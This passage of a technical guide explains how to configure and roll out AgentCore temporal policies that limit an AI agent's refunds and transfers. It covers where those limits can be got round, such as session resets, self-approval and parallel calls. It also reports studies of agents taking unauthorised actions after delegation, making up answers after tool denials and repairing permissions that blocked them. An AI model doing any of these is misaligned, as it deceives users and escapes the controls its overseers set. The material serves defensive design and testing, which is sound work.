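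A policy uses operators to check for these events. `formerly within 1h` is true if a matching event happened in the past hour. `since within` is true if some condition has held since an earlier event. `count` counts the matching events, and `sum` adds up one of their fields. AWS allows at most 25 temporal policies per engine, three operators per policy and a window of 24 hours.

The history belongs to a session. The agent's program chooses a session identifier and sends it in a header with every request. AgentCore combines the identifier with the caller's identity, so two callers who send the same identifier still have separate histories. A session starts with the first request that carries its identifier and expires after 24 hours without activity.

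Rules that depend on the order and timing of calls are harder to check. InfoQ notes that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, so a team gets less help finding policies that allow everything or nothing. The team also has to test calls in different orders and with different timing.

### Approval before a large refund

Suppose the shop wants to let its agent issue refunds of $500 to $2,000 if a supervisor has approved them. It adds a tool, `request_approval`, which sends the order number and amount to a supervisor and returns the answer. This permit then sits beside the existing one for smaller refunds:

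```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop gateway's identifier>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "customer-service" &&
  context.input.amount >= 500 &&
  context.input.amount <= 2000
}
when temporal {
  formerly within 30m
    AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___request_approval"::response{
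      eventResource: resource,
      input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
      input.amount: context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

Inside the event's braces, `input.order_id` is the order number in the earlier approval, and `context.input.order_id` is the order number in the refund being decided. Requiring them to match stops an approval for one order from covering a refund on another. The shop also needs an ordinary permit for `request_approval`.

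| What happened earlier in the session | Refund requested | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $750 on order A | Deny |
| Supervisor approved $750 on order A | $750 on order A | Allow |
| Supervisor approved $750 on order A | $750 on order B | Deny |
| Supervisor approved $750 on order A | $900 on order A | Deny |
| Supervisor refused $750 on order A | $750 on order A | Deny |
| Supervisor approved $750 on order A 45 minutes ago | $750 on order A | Deny |
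| Supervisor approved $750 on order A, and the agent paid it | Another $750 on order A | Allow |

The last row is a mistake because one approval allows any number of refunds within the 30 minutes. AWS publishes a similar rule for a bank, in which refunds over $500 need a supervisor's approval for that charge. The bank's rule is looser still, because the approval has to match the charge but not the amount.

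An AWS pattern for single-use approvals uses `since` to require that no transfer has completed since the latest approval. This works when calls run one after another, but not when they overlap. If the agent sends two refunds in quick succession, the engine decides on the second before the first has completed, so both pass. A rule can prevent this by counting refund requests for each order and forbidding the second. The agent then can't retry a refund that failed for technical reasons, but a person can check whether the money moved before trying again.

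The approval must also be a value the model can't set. The shop's rule reads `output.approved`, which the tool returns. A sample in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* instead checks for `input.status: "approved"`, an argument that the caller of the approval tool supplies. If the agent can call that tool, it can approve its own trades.

### The call under decision counts itself

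When a temporal rule refers to the tool the agent is calling, AgentCore includes the current call in the history. To allow at most three refunds an hour, the shop could write a forbid on the refund tool that applies when `n > 3`, where `n` is the number of refund requests in the session over the past hour.

Someone who assumes that `n` counts only earlier refunds would write `n >= 3` to refuse a refund after three have already been made, but this rule allows only two because `n` also counts the current refund.

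| Refund within the hour | Value of `n` | With `n > 3` | With `n >= 3` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | Allow | Allow |
| Second | 2 | Allow | Allow |
| Third | 3 | Allow | Deny |
| Fourth | 4 | Deny | Deny |

Totals work the same way. An AWS sample forbids transfers when the total is `>= 3000`. With transfers of $1,000, the third brings the total to $3,000, so the engine denies it. A team that wants to allow a total of $3,000 needs `> 3000`.

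A cooling-off rule that forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last has to check for an earlier `response`. If it checks for a `request` instead, every transfer matches its own request, and the engine denies them all.

AWS is unclear about whether refused attempts count towards a limit. Its event schema describes a `request` event as one for each "authorized request", which suggests that they don't. But according to its article on drafting Dogwood from plain English, a sum of requests includes every attempt, even a denied one. If denied attempts do count, and a session with a $3,000 cap has used $1,000 when the model mistypes a $50 transfer as $50,000, the denied request would block every further transfer until it drops out of the window. An agent that retries every few minutes could also keep itself over a limit on the number of calls indefinitely. A team can test this by sending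 one oversized request and then a small one.

### Steps that never become responses

A rule that depends on an earlier `response` can be satisfied only if that earlier step succeeds. If the shop forgets to permit `request_approval`, AgentCore records each attempt as an `error` instead of the `response` that the approval rule requires, so the agent can't issue any large refund. An engineer who starts from the refused refund will see that no permit matched and may rewrite the refund permit, when the missing permit is the one for `request_approval`. In a longer chain where each step requires the one before, a missing permit for the first step blocks all the rest.

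Rules that look for errors can trigger on tool failures as well as policy denials. An AWS sample forbids transfers for three minutes after a policy denies a balance lookup, treating the denial as a sign of trouble. But AgentCore records an `error` in both cases, so the sample would also block transfers if the balance service returned an error.

A call can be refused because of its timing even when every permit is in place. AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes, and many agents send several calls at once to save time. If the shop's agent requests an approval and the refund together, the engine will refuse the refund because the approval isn't in the history yet. The agent's program has to wait for the answer before it sends a call that depends on it.

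Caps have the opposite problem. InfoQ reports an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all $6,000, because no transfer has finished when the rule is checked. A rule that adds up requests refuses the third transfer. AgentCore handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session, but that doesn't help here, since it can make all three decisions before any tool returns. As a rule of thumb, prerequisites should check for responses and caps should add up requests.

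### Permits that cancel each other's conditions

AWS's private-banking example shows how easily one temporal permit can let an agent bypass the conditions in others. The bank wants every trade to meet several conditions, including a recent market price, a session total under $60,000 and an advisor's approval for large trades. AWS writes each condition as a separate permit for the trading tool, but Cedar needs only one matching permit to allow a trade. An agent that fetched a price ten seconds ago could therefore make a $30,000 trade without approval, although AWS's table of expected results lists that trade as denied.

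The example has other faults:

- The permit meant to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from the advisor uses `unless` where it needs `when`. It permits trades when nobody has been in contact.
- The permit meant to check the portfolio number compares client profile numbers and never mentions the portfolio.
- The permit meant to cap trades adds up the `cost` argument of price lookups, not of trades.

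Most of the samples also leave the target's name out of the tool's name, so at first they would probably match nothing or fail validation. If a team corrected the names to end this lockout, its permits would then allow too much.

The fix is to write one permit for trading and a separate forbid for each condition, in the form "forbid unless the price is recent". A trade is then allowed only if it meets every condition. One permit could in principle hold all the conditions, but the limit of three operators per policy makes them hard to fit.

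### Where a session begins and ends

The requirement for a session identifier also applies to calls to tools that the temporal policy doesn't mention, so on a shared engine, a temporal rule written for one agent could presumably stop another team's agent on a different gateway. AWS's documentation states that the gateway never generates an identifier, but its banking article states that it does. Generating a new one for each call would be no better than generating none, because every call would start with an empty history.

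The choice of identifier decides how much history a rule takes into account.

| New identifier for each | History available | Consequence in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | One customer's complaint | A second conversation starts with a fresh limit |
| Employee | All the employee's recent work | Limits carry over between unrelated complaints |
| Task | One piece of work | The program has to decide where a task starts and ends |
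| Request | Only the current call | Caps never take effect, and no approval ever counts |

AWS recommends one session per conversation as a starting point. Its code samples use the placeholder identifier `12345678-1234-1234-1234-123456789012`. A team that copies a sample without changing the identifier puts all of a caller's conversations in one session. If the shop's agent also always signs in under a single identity, every customer's refunds count towards the same limit. On a gateway that doesn't check callers, everyone who sends the same identifier shares a history.

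Limits apply only within one session. Because the caller supplies the session identifier, AWS warns that a rate limit isn't a security control against someone determined to get round it. If the agent's program sets the identifier and the model can't change it, a prompt injection shouldn't be able to reset the count. But an agent that can run its own code and make its own web requests may be able to reset it by starting a new session.

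A fixed identifier for each user can enforce a daily limit across conversations, which AWS suggests for a cap of ten transfers a day. But two employees in the shop still have separate histories under their own identifiers, so each could refund the same order. A refund next week also falls outside the 24-hour window. "One refund per order" therefore belongs in the refund function or the order database, which every refund has to pass through. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced separate rate limiting in the gateway for plain limits on traffic, launched at the same time as temporal policies.

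When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, the next request in each open session fails with an HTTP 409 error, and the agent's program has to start a new session. AWS's banking article says that any change to the engine's policies has this effect. The new session has no record of earlier approvals, so a supervisor who approved a refund at 2:00 has to approve it again if an administrator adjusts a limit at 2:05. Spending limits also reset, so an agent that had paid out $900 of a $1,000 allowance can pay out another $1,000. A program that responds to the error by restarting the whole task could repeat a refund it had already made. Policy changes are therefore safest when few agents are working.

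### History that gets lost between services

A request may pass through several services before it reaches a tool. For example, a customer's message might go through a gateway to an agent running on AWS, which calls a tool through a second gateway. To use the same history, the second gateway needs the session and the identity of the original caller. AgentCore carries both in a signed token called the Workload Access Token, which the first gateway obtains with the IAM permission described earlier.

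AgentCore passes this token along automatically as long as every service in the chain is part of AgentCore. If the request goes through something else, such as the shop's own server, the team has to make that server forward the token. The server should copy the token's header unchanged, because AWS tells developers never to set, change or remove it. The token lasts 15 minutes, so it might expire before a slow step finishes, such as a person reviewing the request.

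The gateway and all its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region because, according to AWS, temporal policies don't control requests from a gateway to an agent in another account or region. A missing session identifier causes an error that somebody will notice, but a cap that doesn't cover part of the chain may fail without an error. Large companies often keep separate accounts for separate teams, so before they rely on a temporal rule, they should deliberately exceed the limit through the full chain and confirm that the last call fails.

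### Permission at one boundary doesn't cover the next

Even when an agent's earlier calls have followed the request, permission for one step doesn't cover the next. Zhou and Zhang's report-writing agent, described earlier, needs separate permission to read the records, disclose them to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewing agent and send the result to its recipient, because each step crosses a different trust boundary.

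Restrictions can also be lost between one system and another. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that allows sending any mail. The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver anything to anyone, even though every component has followed its own rules. The same could happen in the shop if a Cedar policy restricted refunds to one order but a second route to the refund function accepted any caller with a valid key.

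Delegation and retries create a similar problem with quantities. If a user authorises one purchase and the agent hands the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item, they can buy two. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent, before it acts, checks the remaining allowance and reserves part of it in one indivisible step. An operation that timed out should keep its reservation until somebody finds out whether it went through. Ordinary software recognises a retry by its unchanged identifier, but an agent may retry with different arguments or a different tool, which makes duplicates harder to spot.

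### Does a user's restriction survive delegation?

Users also set limits in words, such as "prepare the payments but don't send them". In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still follow such limits when one agent passes work to another. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task had some steps to complete and at least three actions that the user had told the agents not to take. In one task, the agents were asked to check a queue of supplier payments and draft a batch for approval, but not to pay anyone. They had access to the payment tools throughout, and nobody attacked the agents or tried to mislead them.

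The experiment compared a single agent, groups of two to eight equal agents, and hierarchies in which one to three levels of supervisors directed the workers. It included 90,000 runs across several models, with and without two defences. The table shows averages across five models without any defence.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 0.4% | About 85% |
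| Equal agents | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisors and workers | 11.7% | 97.1% |

Agents in hierarchies finished more of the work but took unauthorised actions far more often. The rate of unauthorised actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Adding more agents of equal rank had almost no effect, so the number of agents doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues attribute it to supervisors restating the task, which means workers receive a supervisor's version instead of the user's own words. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handover.

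Unauthorised actions occurred in 24.9% of tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol supervised workers running the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, compared with 1.0% when every agent ran Sol and roughly 9% when every agent ran Nano. Sol often dropped the restriction when it restated the task. Nano workers then took unauthorised actions, which Sol workers rarely did. A team that tests only its supervising model would miss this difference between workers.

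Xu and colleagues then tried two defences. In both, a separate agent first turned the user's request into a rule for each tool: allow it now, allow it after approval, or never allow it.

- **Checking against the original request.** The rules stayed outside the chain of agents, and the system compared every call with them. Unauthorised actions fell in every configuration, and completion fell by 1.6 percentage points overall.
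- **Passing the rules down the chain.** Each agent could tighten the rules for the next but never loosen them. Unauthorised actions stopped entirely, but the rules also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points.

The second defence failed because supervisors couldn't predict what their workers would need and tightened the rules too far. Wrongful refusals compound here too, because each handover adds another chance of one.

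These results come from simulated offices, and the deeper hierarchies also had more handovers and tool calls, so depth alone may not be the cause. In the main runs, the system automatically approved every confirmation request, so the small drop in task completion was measured as if the user always agreed. The count of unauthorised actions is more reliable, because it came from fixed rules and two human raters reproduced it exactly.

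AgentCore resembles the better defence in that its policies sit at the gateway, where no agent can rewrite them. But its token carries the caller's identity and session, not the user's instructions. If a supervisor at the shop asks an agent to draft a $450 refund and wait for approval, the ordinary permit would still let a worker agent pay it. To enforce the wait, the shop would also need to require a recorded approval for that refund.

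### History-based rules or fewer tools

According to Brooker, the simplest way to constrain an agent is to limit its tools. An agent with no email tool can't leak an address by email, however it combines its other calls. This control needs no session, event history or token passed between services. It applies across conversations, and Cedar's analysis tools still work on the policies.

Fewer tools can also reduce wrongful refusals. The shop could replace its separate lookup, refund and email tools with one tool that reads the purchase price, checks for an earlier refund, pays the customer and writes to the address on file. The agent would then make one call instead of three, and couldn't pay the refund only to be refused permission to send the email. If each call still has a 99% chance of going through, cutting a task from 20 calls to eight raises the chance of finishing it from 82% to 92%.

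A combined tool is less flexible. It can't handle a customer who wants a replacement instead of a refund unless somebody has foreseen that case and written code for it. It also moves rules from the gateway into the tool's code, where AWS considers them harder to audit. Splitting the work between two agents, one that reads records and one that sends messages, keeps more flexibility but brings back the handovers that caused trouble in MasDrift. The reading agent can also include the private data in its message to the other agent.

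If Zhou and Zhang's report-writing agent can do the work locally, a team can remove the outside processing service and lose little. An agent that issues refunds needs the refund tool, so the team has to choose how to enforce the rule on its use, and that choice depends on what information must be stored to apply the rule. For the shop, it is probably best to keep permanent facts, such as which orders have been refunded, in the database, and to use a temporal policy for the supervisor's approval, which only has to last half an hour in one session.

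## What a log-only trial can and cannot show

A log-only trial tests a team's policies on its own agents and callers, which no published experiment can do. AgentCore records a decision on each call but lets the call through regardless. When Kanno tried this in December 2025 with a $1,000 refund limit, a $2,000 refund went through. This lack of protection may be acceptable for an agent that has worked without limits for months, but a new agent with a refund tool should start on test orders.

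### Two controls that share a name

Two AgentCore settings can take the value `LOG_ONLY`. One is the engine's mode, which an administrator sets when attaching the engine to a gateway. The other is an individual policy's enforcement mode. Only policies in `ACTIVE` mode count towards the engine's decision, and the gateway acts on that decision only if the engine's mode is `ENFORCE`.

| Engine's mode | Policy's mode | What happens | Suitable use |
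| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `ENFORCE` | `ACTIVE` | The policy counts, and the gateway enforces the decision | Normal operation |
| `ENFORCE` | `LOG_ONLY` | AgentCore only records this policy's result, while active policies still apply | Trying one new policy |
| `LOG_ONLY` | `ACTIVE` | The policy counts towards a decision that the gateway records but ignores | Trying a whole set of policies |
| `LOG_ONLY` | `LOG_ONLY` | AgentCore records the policy's result separately from a decision that the gateway ignores | Trying an extra policy during a trial of the set |

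A log-only permit grants nothing. If the shop cautiously puts all its first policies in log-only mode but attaches the engine in enforcing mode, no active permit exists and the engine denies every call. For a first trial, the engine should be in log-only mode and the policies should be active.

A policy can have the status `ACTIVE` and the enforcement mode `LOG_ONLY` at the same time, so an administrator who checks only the status may think that its limits are in force.

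### What happens if nobody sets the mode

In AWS, the enforcement mode for a single policy is optional and defaults to `ACTIVE`. If an administrator omits it when adding a forbid policy to an enforcing engine, the policy starts blocking calls within seconds.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the policy engine's default mode. The guide to log-only testing gives `ENFORCE` as the default, but the *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* page marks the field as required, so a direct request that omits it should fail. AWS's experimental library for defining policy engines in code defaults to `LOG_ONLY`. The script that set up Kanno's gateway and the official tutorial both set the mode to `ENFORCE`.

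The same omission could therefore cause a lockout with one tool and leave every limit unenforced with another. Users would report the lockout but have no reason to report a missing limit. It is safest to set both modes explicitly and then read them back from the live gateway.

### Matches, flips and incomplete evaluations

AWS provides three main metrics for log-only policies:

- `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests that a log-only policy matched.
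- `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts the requests whose decision would have changed if the policy had been active.
- `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete` indicates that AgentCore evaluated the log-only policies only partially, so some matches or flips may be missing.

In a first trial with a log-only engine and active policies, the flip count could stay at zero while the engine recorded hundreds of denials, so the team has to count those denials in the traces. Kanno found that the ordinary log entries for a permitted $500 refund and a forbidden $2,000 refund looked alike, and that only the trace contained the decision "DENY". The dashboard's chart showed denials in blue and approvals in red, which is easy to misread.

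What a flip means depends on the kind of policy.

| Policy on trial | Matches without flips | Flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbid | The engine already denies every call that it matches | It would block calls that now succeed |
| Permit | Another permit already allows these calls, or a forbid blocks them anyway | It would allow calls that now fail |

If a policy has no matches in a log-only trial, either the agent never made a call the policy was meant to match or the policy is faulty. Sending a call that should match will show which.

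A log-only permit for a new tool may record nothing on an enforcing gateway, because the tool stays off the agent's list until an active permit covers it.

AgentCore tests each log-only policy against the active policies, but not against other log-only policies. Suppose the shop is trying out a permit for refunds of $500 to $2,000, together with a forbid on refunds in that range when the customer has kept the goods. The active policies already deny every refund of $500 or more, so the trial shows the forbid changing no decisions. That result is correct if the shop promotes only the forbid, but if it promotes both policies, the forbid will block refunds that the permit would otherwise allow.

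### Taking one policy into force and back

Suppose the shop's refund permit is in force and the team wants to add the corrected returns forbid, which blocks a refund unless `returned` is present and true. An administrator creates the forbid in log-only mode. Over two weeks the agent makes 1,200 refund calls. The forbid matches 84 of them and would change 70 from allowed to refused. The engine had already refused the other 14 because they were for $500 or more.

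Someone from the refunds desk compares the 70 calls with the order records. In 52 cases the customer had kept the goods, so the forbid was right. In the other 18 the customer had returned the goods, but the agent had left out `returned`. Enforcing the forbid now would wrongly block 1.5% of refund calls. The team makes `returned` a required argument, rechecks its policies against the new schema and repeats the trial. The second trial produces 55 flips, all on goods that customers had kept, so the forbid is ready to enforce.

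The aim was to have no wrong flips, meaning no decisions that the policy would have changed incorrectly. Having no flips at all was not the aim, because a forbid rule that would have changed no decisions may be unnecessary or broken. The number of flips doesn't show which were wrong, so a person has to read them.

To promote the policy, the administrator sets its enforcement mode to `ACTIVE` with `UpdatePolicy`. The policy keeps its name, identifier and wording. The change takes effect after a few seconds, so a test sent immediately may still get the old behaviour.

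The same operation can return the policy to log-only mode. This lets through the calls that a forbid had been blocking, but it removes the access that a permit had been granting. An administrator who put the refund permit in log-only mode to relax the rules would stop every refund that no other permit allows.

AWS's example of moving a policy from log-only mode to enforcement also changes the policy. It tests a filter for violent content with a threshold of 0.7, then uses a single request to lower the threshold to 0.65 and enforce the filter. According to the metric's description, AgentCore reports a confidence score when a log-only policy matches. If it reports scores only then, the trial would contain no scores between 0.65 and 0.7, the range the new threshold would affect. Elsewhere on the page, however, AWS implies that every request gets a score. Starting the trial with a low threshold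 avoids the problem. A policy whose wording has changed should go through log-only mode again.

### How much a run of zeros proves

AWS calls decision flips the key signal for promotion and says that "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic". This is true of the requests in the trial if AgentCore evaluated them completely and the active policies stay the same. Whether it also holds for future requests depends on how well the trial's requests represent them.

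Suppose a forbid would block a proportion `p` of requests, and the requests are independent. The chance of seeing no flips in `n` requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a run of zeros leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column applies the bound to tasks of 20 calls, any one of which can stop the task.

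| Requests with no flips | Upper bound on the flip rate | Share of 20-call tasks that could stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | About 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 0.6% |

To finish 99% of 20-call tasks, an agent can face no more than about one wrongful refusal in 2,000 calls, as calculated earlier. A team would need about 6,000 calls without a wrongful refusal to support a claim that its policy meets that limit.

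A log-only trial can miss rare calls. If the agent makes a certain call once in 1,000 requests on average, a trial of 1,000 requests has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of missing it. A trial of about 3,000 requests cuts that chance to 5%.

Real requests aren't independent, so the true bound is usually weaker. If 1,000 calls come from only 50 conversations, and calls in the same conversation tend to pass or fail together, it is safer to count conversations. The upper bound is then 3/50, or 6% of conversations.

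The formula doesn't cover scheduled work. If the shop's agent pays suppliers on the first of each month, a trial from the 5th to the 18th misses that job, however many calls it records. A two-week trial that starts on a random day misses it about half the time. A trial can also miss product recalls and the rush of returns after Christmas. A team should list these jobs and run each one deliberately.

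*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a similar method that uses recorded work. A program turns written policies into rules, then replays recordings of an unprotected agent to find the calls that the rules would have refused. The researchers looked at runs in which the agent had completed the task correctly, because a refusal there is more likely to be a mistake. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in those runs.

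Yu and colleagues set the warning level at 90%, and none of the rules in the final customer-service tests reached it. The worst refused five of a tool's only six calls, or 83.3%, which was still below the warning level. For another rule, the successful runs contained no relevant calls. They therefore call their figures "a screening result rather than a certificate", and the description also fits a log-only trial. The shop can use their method by first checking the would-be denials in conversations that ended well.

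### How agents behave after a refusal

A log-only trial doesn't block any requests, so it can't show what an agent does after a refusal. When the shop's agent requested a $750 refund during the trial, the refund went through and the agent emailed the customer. Under enforcement, the agent will get an error, and it might then pass the case to an employee, repeat the request, split it into two refunds of $375, or tell the customer that the money is on its way.

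Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on tasks with files, databases and web services. The agents' responses varied with the agent and the obstacle. After the operating system denied permission to a file, the agents reported failure in 78.1% of runs, made up an answer in 15.3% and found the right answer in 6.6%. A short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent it cut made-up answers after such denials from 15% to 6%.

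When Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned, agents made up answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% of runs with a clear denial. The denial was safer, which matters for gateways that trim a tool's results, because the agent may not notice that something is missing.

Some agents can also remove the restriction themselves. When the researchers let agents repair the file permissions that had blocked them, one model's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while another's stayed below 5%. An agent should therefore have no access to the policies or roles that limit it. The models in this study are well behind today's best, so a team can't assume its own agent will show the same rates.

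Agents often try again after an unexplained denial. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on customer-service tasks behind a default-deny guard. The guard blocked 983 calls when it gave no explanation, and 719 when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the explanation, the share of denied actions that the agent later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose by only two percentage points, which could be chance.

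An explanation like this would probably help the shop's agent, since AgentCore's "no determining policies" gives it little to act on. But an agent told that a refund needs `returned` set to true may simply set it. A hint to check the returns record or ask an employee is safer.

Some agents respond to a denial by looking for another route, which can be legitimate. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without strict limits on network access, files and privileges. Some agents retried, some found other routes and some gave up. Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost rose by 167.3%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points and its cost rose by 16.0%. Most of the extra failures were runs that timed out or finished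 with a wrong answer. A trial that counts only denials would miss both the added cost and the wrong answers.

Davidovich and colleagues also checked whether each task was still possible. The original solution still worked for 50 tasks, 32 needed a different solution, and seven had become impossible. In a log-only trial, an agent that followed the original solutions could produce logged denials for all 39 tasks in the last two groups, although only the seven impossible tasks would need a policy change.

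Agents seem to rarely ask for help when they are blocked. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put obstacles such as login pages and dead links in front of web agents, and their average success rate fell from 89.4% to 43.7%. The agents wasted steps on futile retries, sometimes broke the sites' access rules, and rarely turned to the user even when only the user could help. These obstacles differ from a gateway's refusal, but a team that relies on agents to report missing permits may not hear about them if the agents behave the same way.

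Designers can influence how an agent responds to a denial. *AC4A* (2026) offers settings that tell the agent to ask the user for permission, suggest a permitted workaround or retry. According to the paper, the most secure choice is for the agent to ask or suggest a permitted workaround while a person controls the permissions. But these settings are instructions in the model's prompt, so the model may not follow them.

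Oso's *How to Prevent Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026) treats a few denials as normal and a stream of them as a sign that the agent is stuck or probing its limits. Oso sells authorisation software, but the advice fits these experiments. A log-only trial can't show how many repeated denials are normal, so the team has to measure that after enforcement begins.

### Three orders of rollout

A team can begin with no permits and add one whenever it finds legitimate work that needs it. This approach is appealing because every permission has a known reason. Oso argues that denying by default forces a team to list its tools and decide who may use each one, on what and under which conditions.

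Finding missing permits can be slow under enforcement, because a refusal hides the calls that would have followed it. A complaint that requires an order lookup, a refund and an email may fail three times before the shop has written all three permits. With a log-only engine, the agent finishes the task and the traces show all three denials at once. However, the traces show only the calls the agent made, which may not match the calls it needs.

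A team can start with one permit that covers the whole gateway and narrow it later. This suits an agent that customers already depend on, because nothing stops on the first day and a few forbids can block the worst calls. However, the team may never narrow the permit, since teams rarely reduce permissions once they have granted them.

The metrics can also make it look safer than it is to delete the broad permit, which is the final step. While that permit is active, the narrow permits on trial record matches but no flips, because the broad permit already allows those calls. If the shop took this as proof that the narrow permits were enough and deleted the broad one, it could lose its stock checks, which no narrow permit covered. A better test is to add log-only forbids for everything the narrow permits leave out, including stock checks and refunds of $500 or more, and to look at their flips,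 which are the calls the shop would lose.

It helps to enforce default-deny on the riskiest tools first, because a few tools may account for most of the potential harm. In the earlier example of a shop with seven tools, supplier payments made up 27 of the 40 points of unneeded access. Restricting them first removes most of the weighted risk, with little danger of disrupting other work. Oso applies the same reasoning to human approval, which it would require based on an action's risk and how easily someone can undo it.

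This order still requires permits for the low-risk tools, and those permits should name each tool. Alternatively, the team can put the risky tools behind a separate gateway. Risk is hard to judge because, as Oso warns, a call described as read-only can still send notifications or start other work.

For the shop's existing agent, enforcing the policy on the riskiest tools first is probably best. Starting with an empty policy suits a new agent that nobody relies on yet. Starting with a broad permit is reasonable where an interruption would do serious harm, but only if a named person has to remove it by a fixed date. These preferences come from reasoning about where the harm lies, because none of the experiments discussed here compared the three orders.

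### A staged rollout

Before the trial, people who know the work should agree on two lists of test calls. The shop's lists might begin like this, once it has added a permit for emails.

| Must be allowed | Must be denied |
| --- | --- |
| Look up an order | Look up an order without the customer-service role |
| Refund 450 on returned goods | Refund 500 on returned goods |
| Refund 450.0 on returned goods | Refund −450 |
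| Email the customer | Refund 450 on goods the customer kept |
| Run each scheduled job | Pay a supplier from a customer-service account |

The AWS tutorial includes one call that must be allowed and one that must be denied. This is the right idea, but each tool and each limit needs its own pair. In log-only mode, both calls can return success, so the test has to compare the decisions in the traces. The calls that must be denied will also take effect, so they need test orders and accounts.

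1. **Check the connection.** Turn on tracing, attach the engine in log-only mode with active policies, and send both lists. Continue when every trace contains the expected decision. A trace with no decision may indicate the missing `GetPolicyEngine` permission described earlier.
2. **Observe real work.** Run the trial across the end of a month and start the rare jobs by hand. Continue when every known task has appeared and the refunds desk has found no wrongful denials in a large enough sample, such as 6,000 calls.
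3. **Rehearse refusals.** On a test gateway that enforces its decisions, give the agent tasks that include forbidden calls. Continue when it reports the refusal truthfully and either stops or asks a person. Sixty successful runs would still leave a failure rate of up to about 5%.
4. **Practise going back.** On the same gateway, return a forbid to log-only mode, restore it, and try the break-glass access arranged earlier. Continue when legitimate calls work again within an agreed time and every limit is back in force.
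5. **Enforce the riskiest limits.** Switch the live engine to enforcing mode, with narrow permits for risky tools and named permits for the rest. Send both lists again. Continue when the allowed calls run, the denied calls fail because of a policy, and the agent finishes about as many legitimate tasks as it did during the trial.
6. **Tighten the rest.** Before narrowing each remaining permit, test the change with a log-only forbid. Make the change when nobody finds a wrong flip, then repeat both lists.

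The team should go through both lists again whenever it changes a policy or a tool. It should also rehearse refusals again when it switches to a new model, because the new model may respond differently to the same denial.
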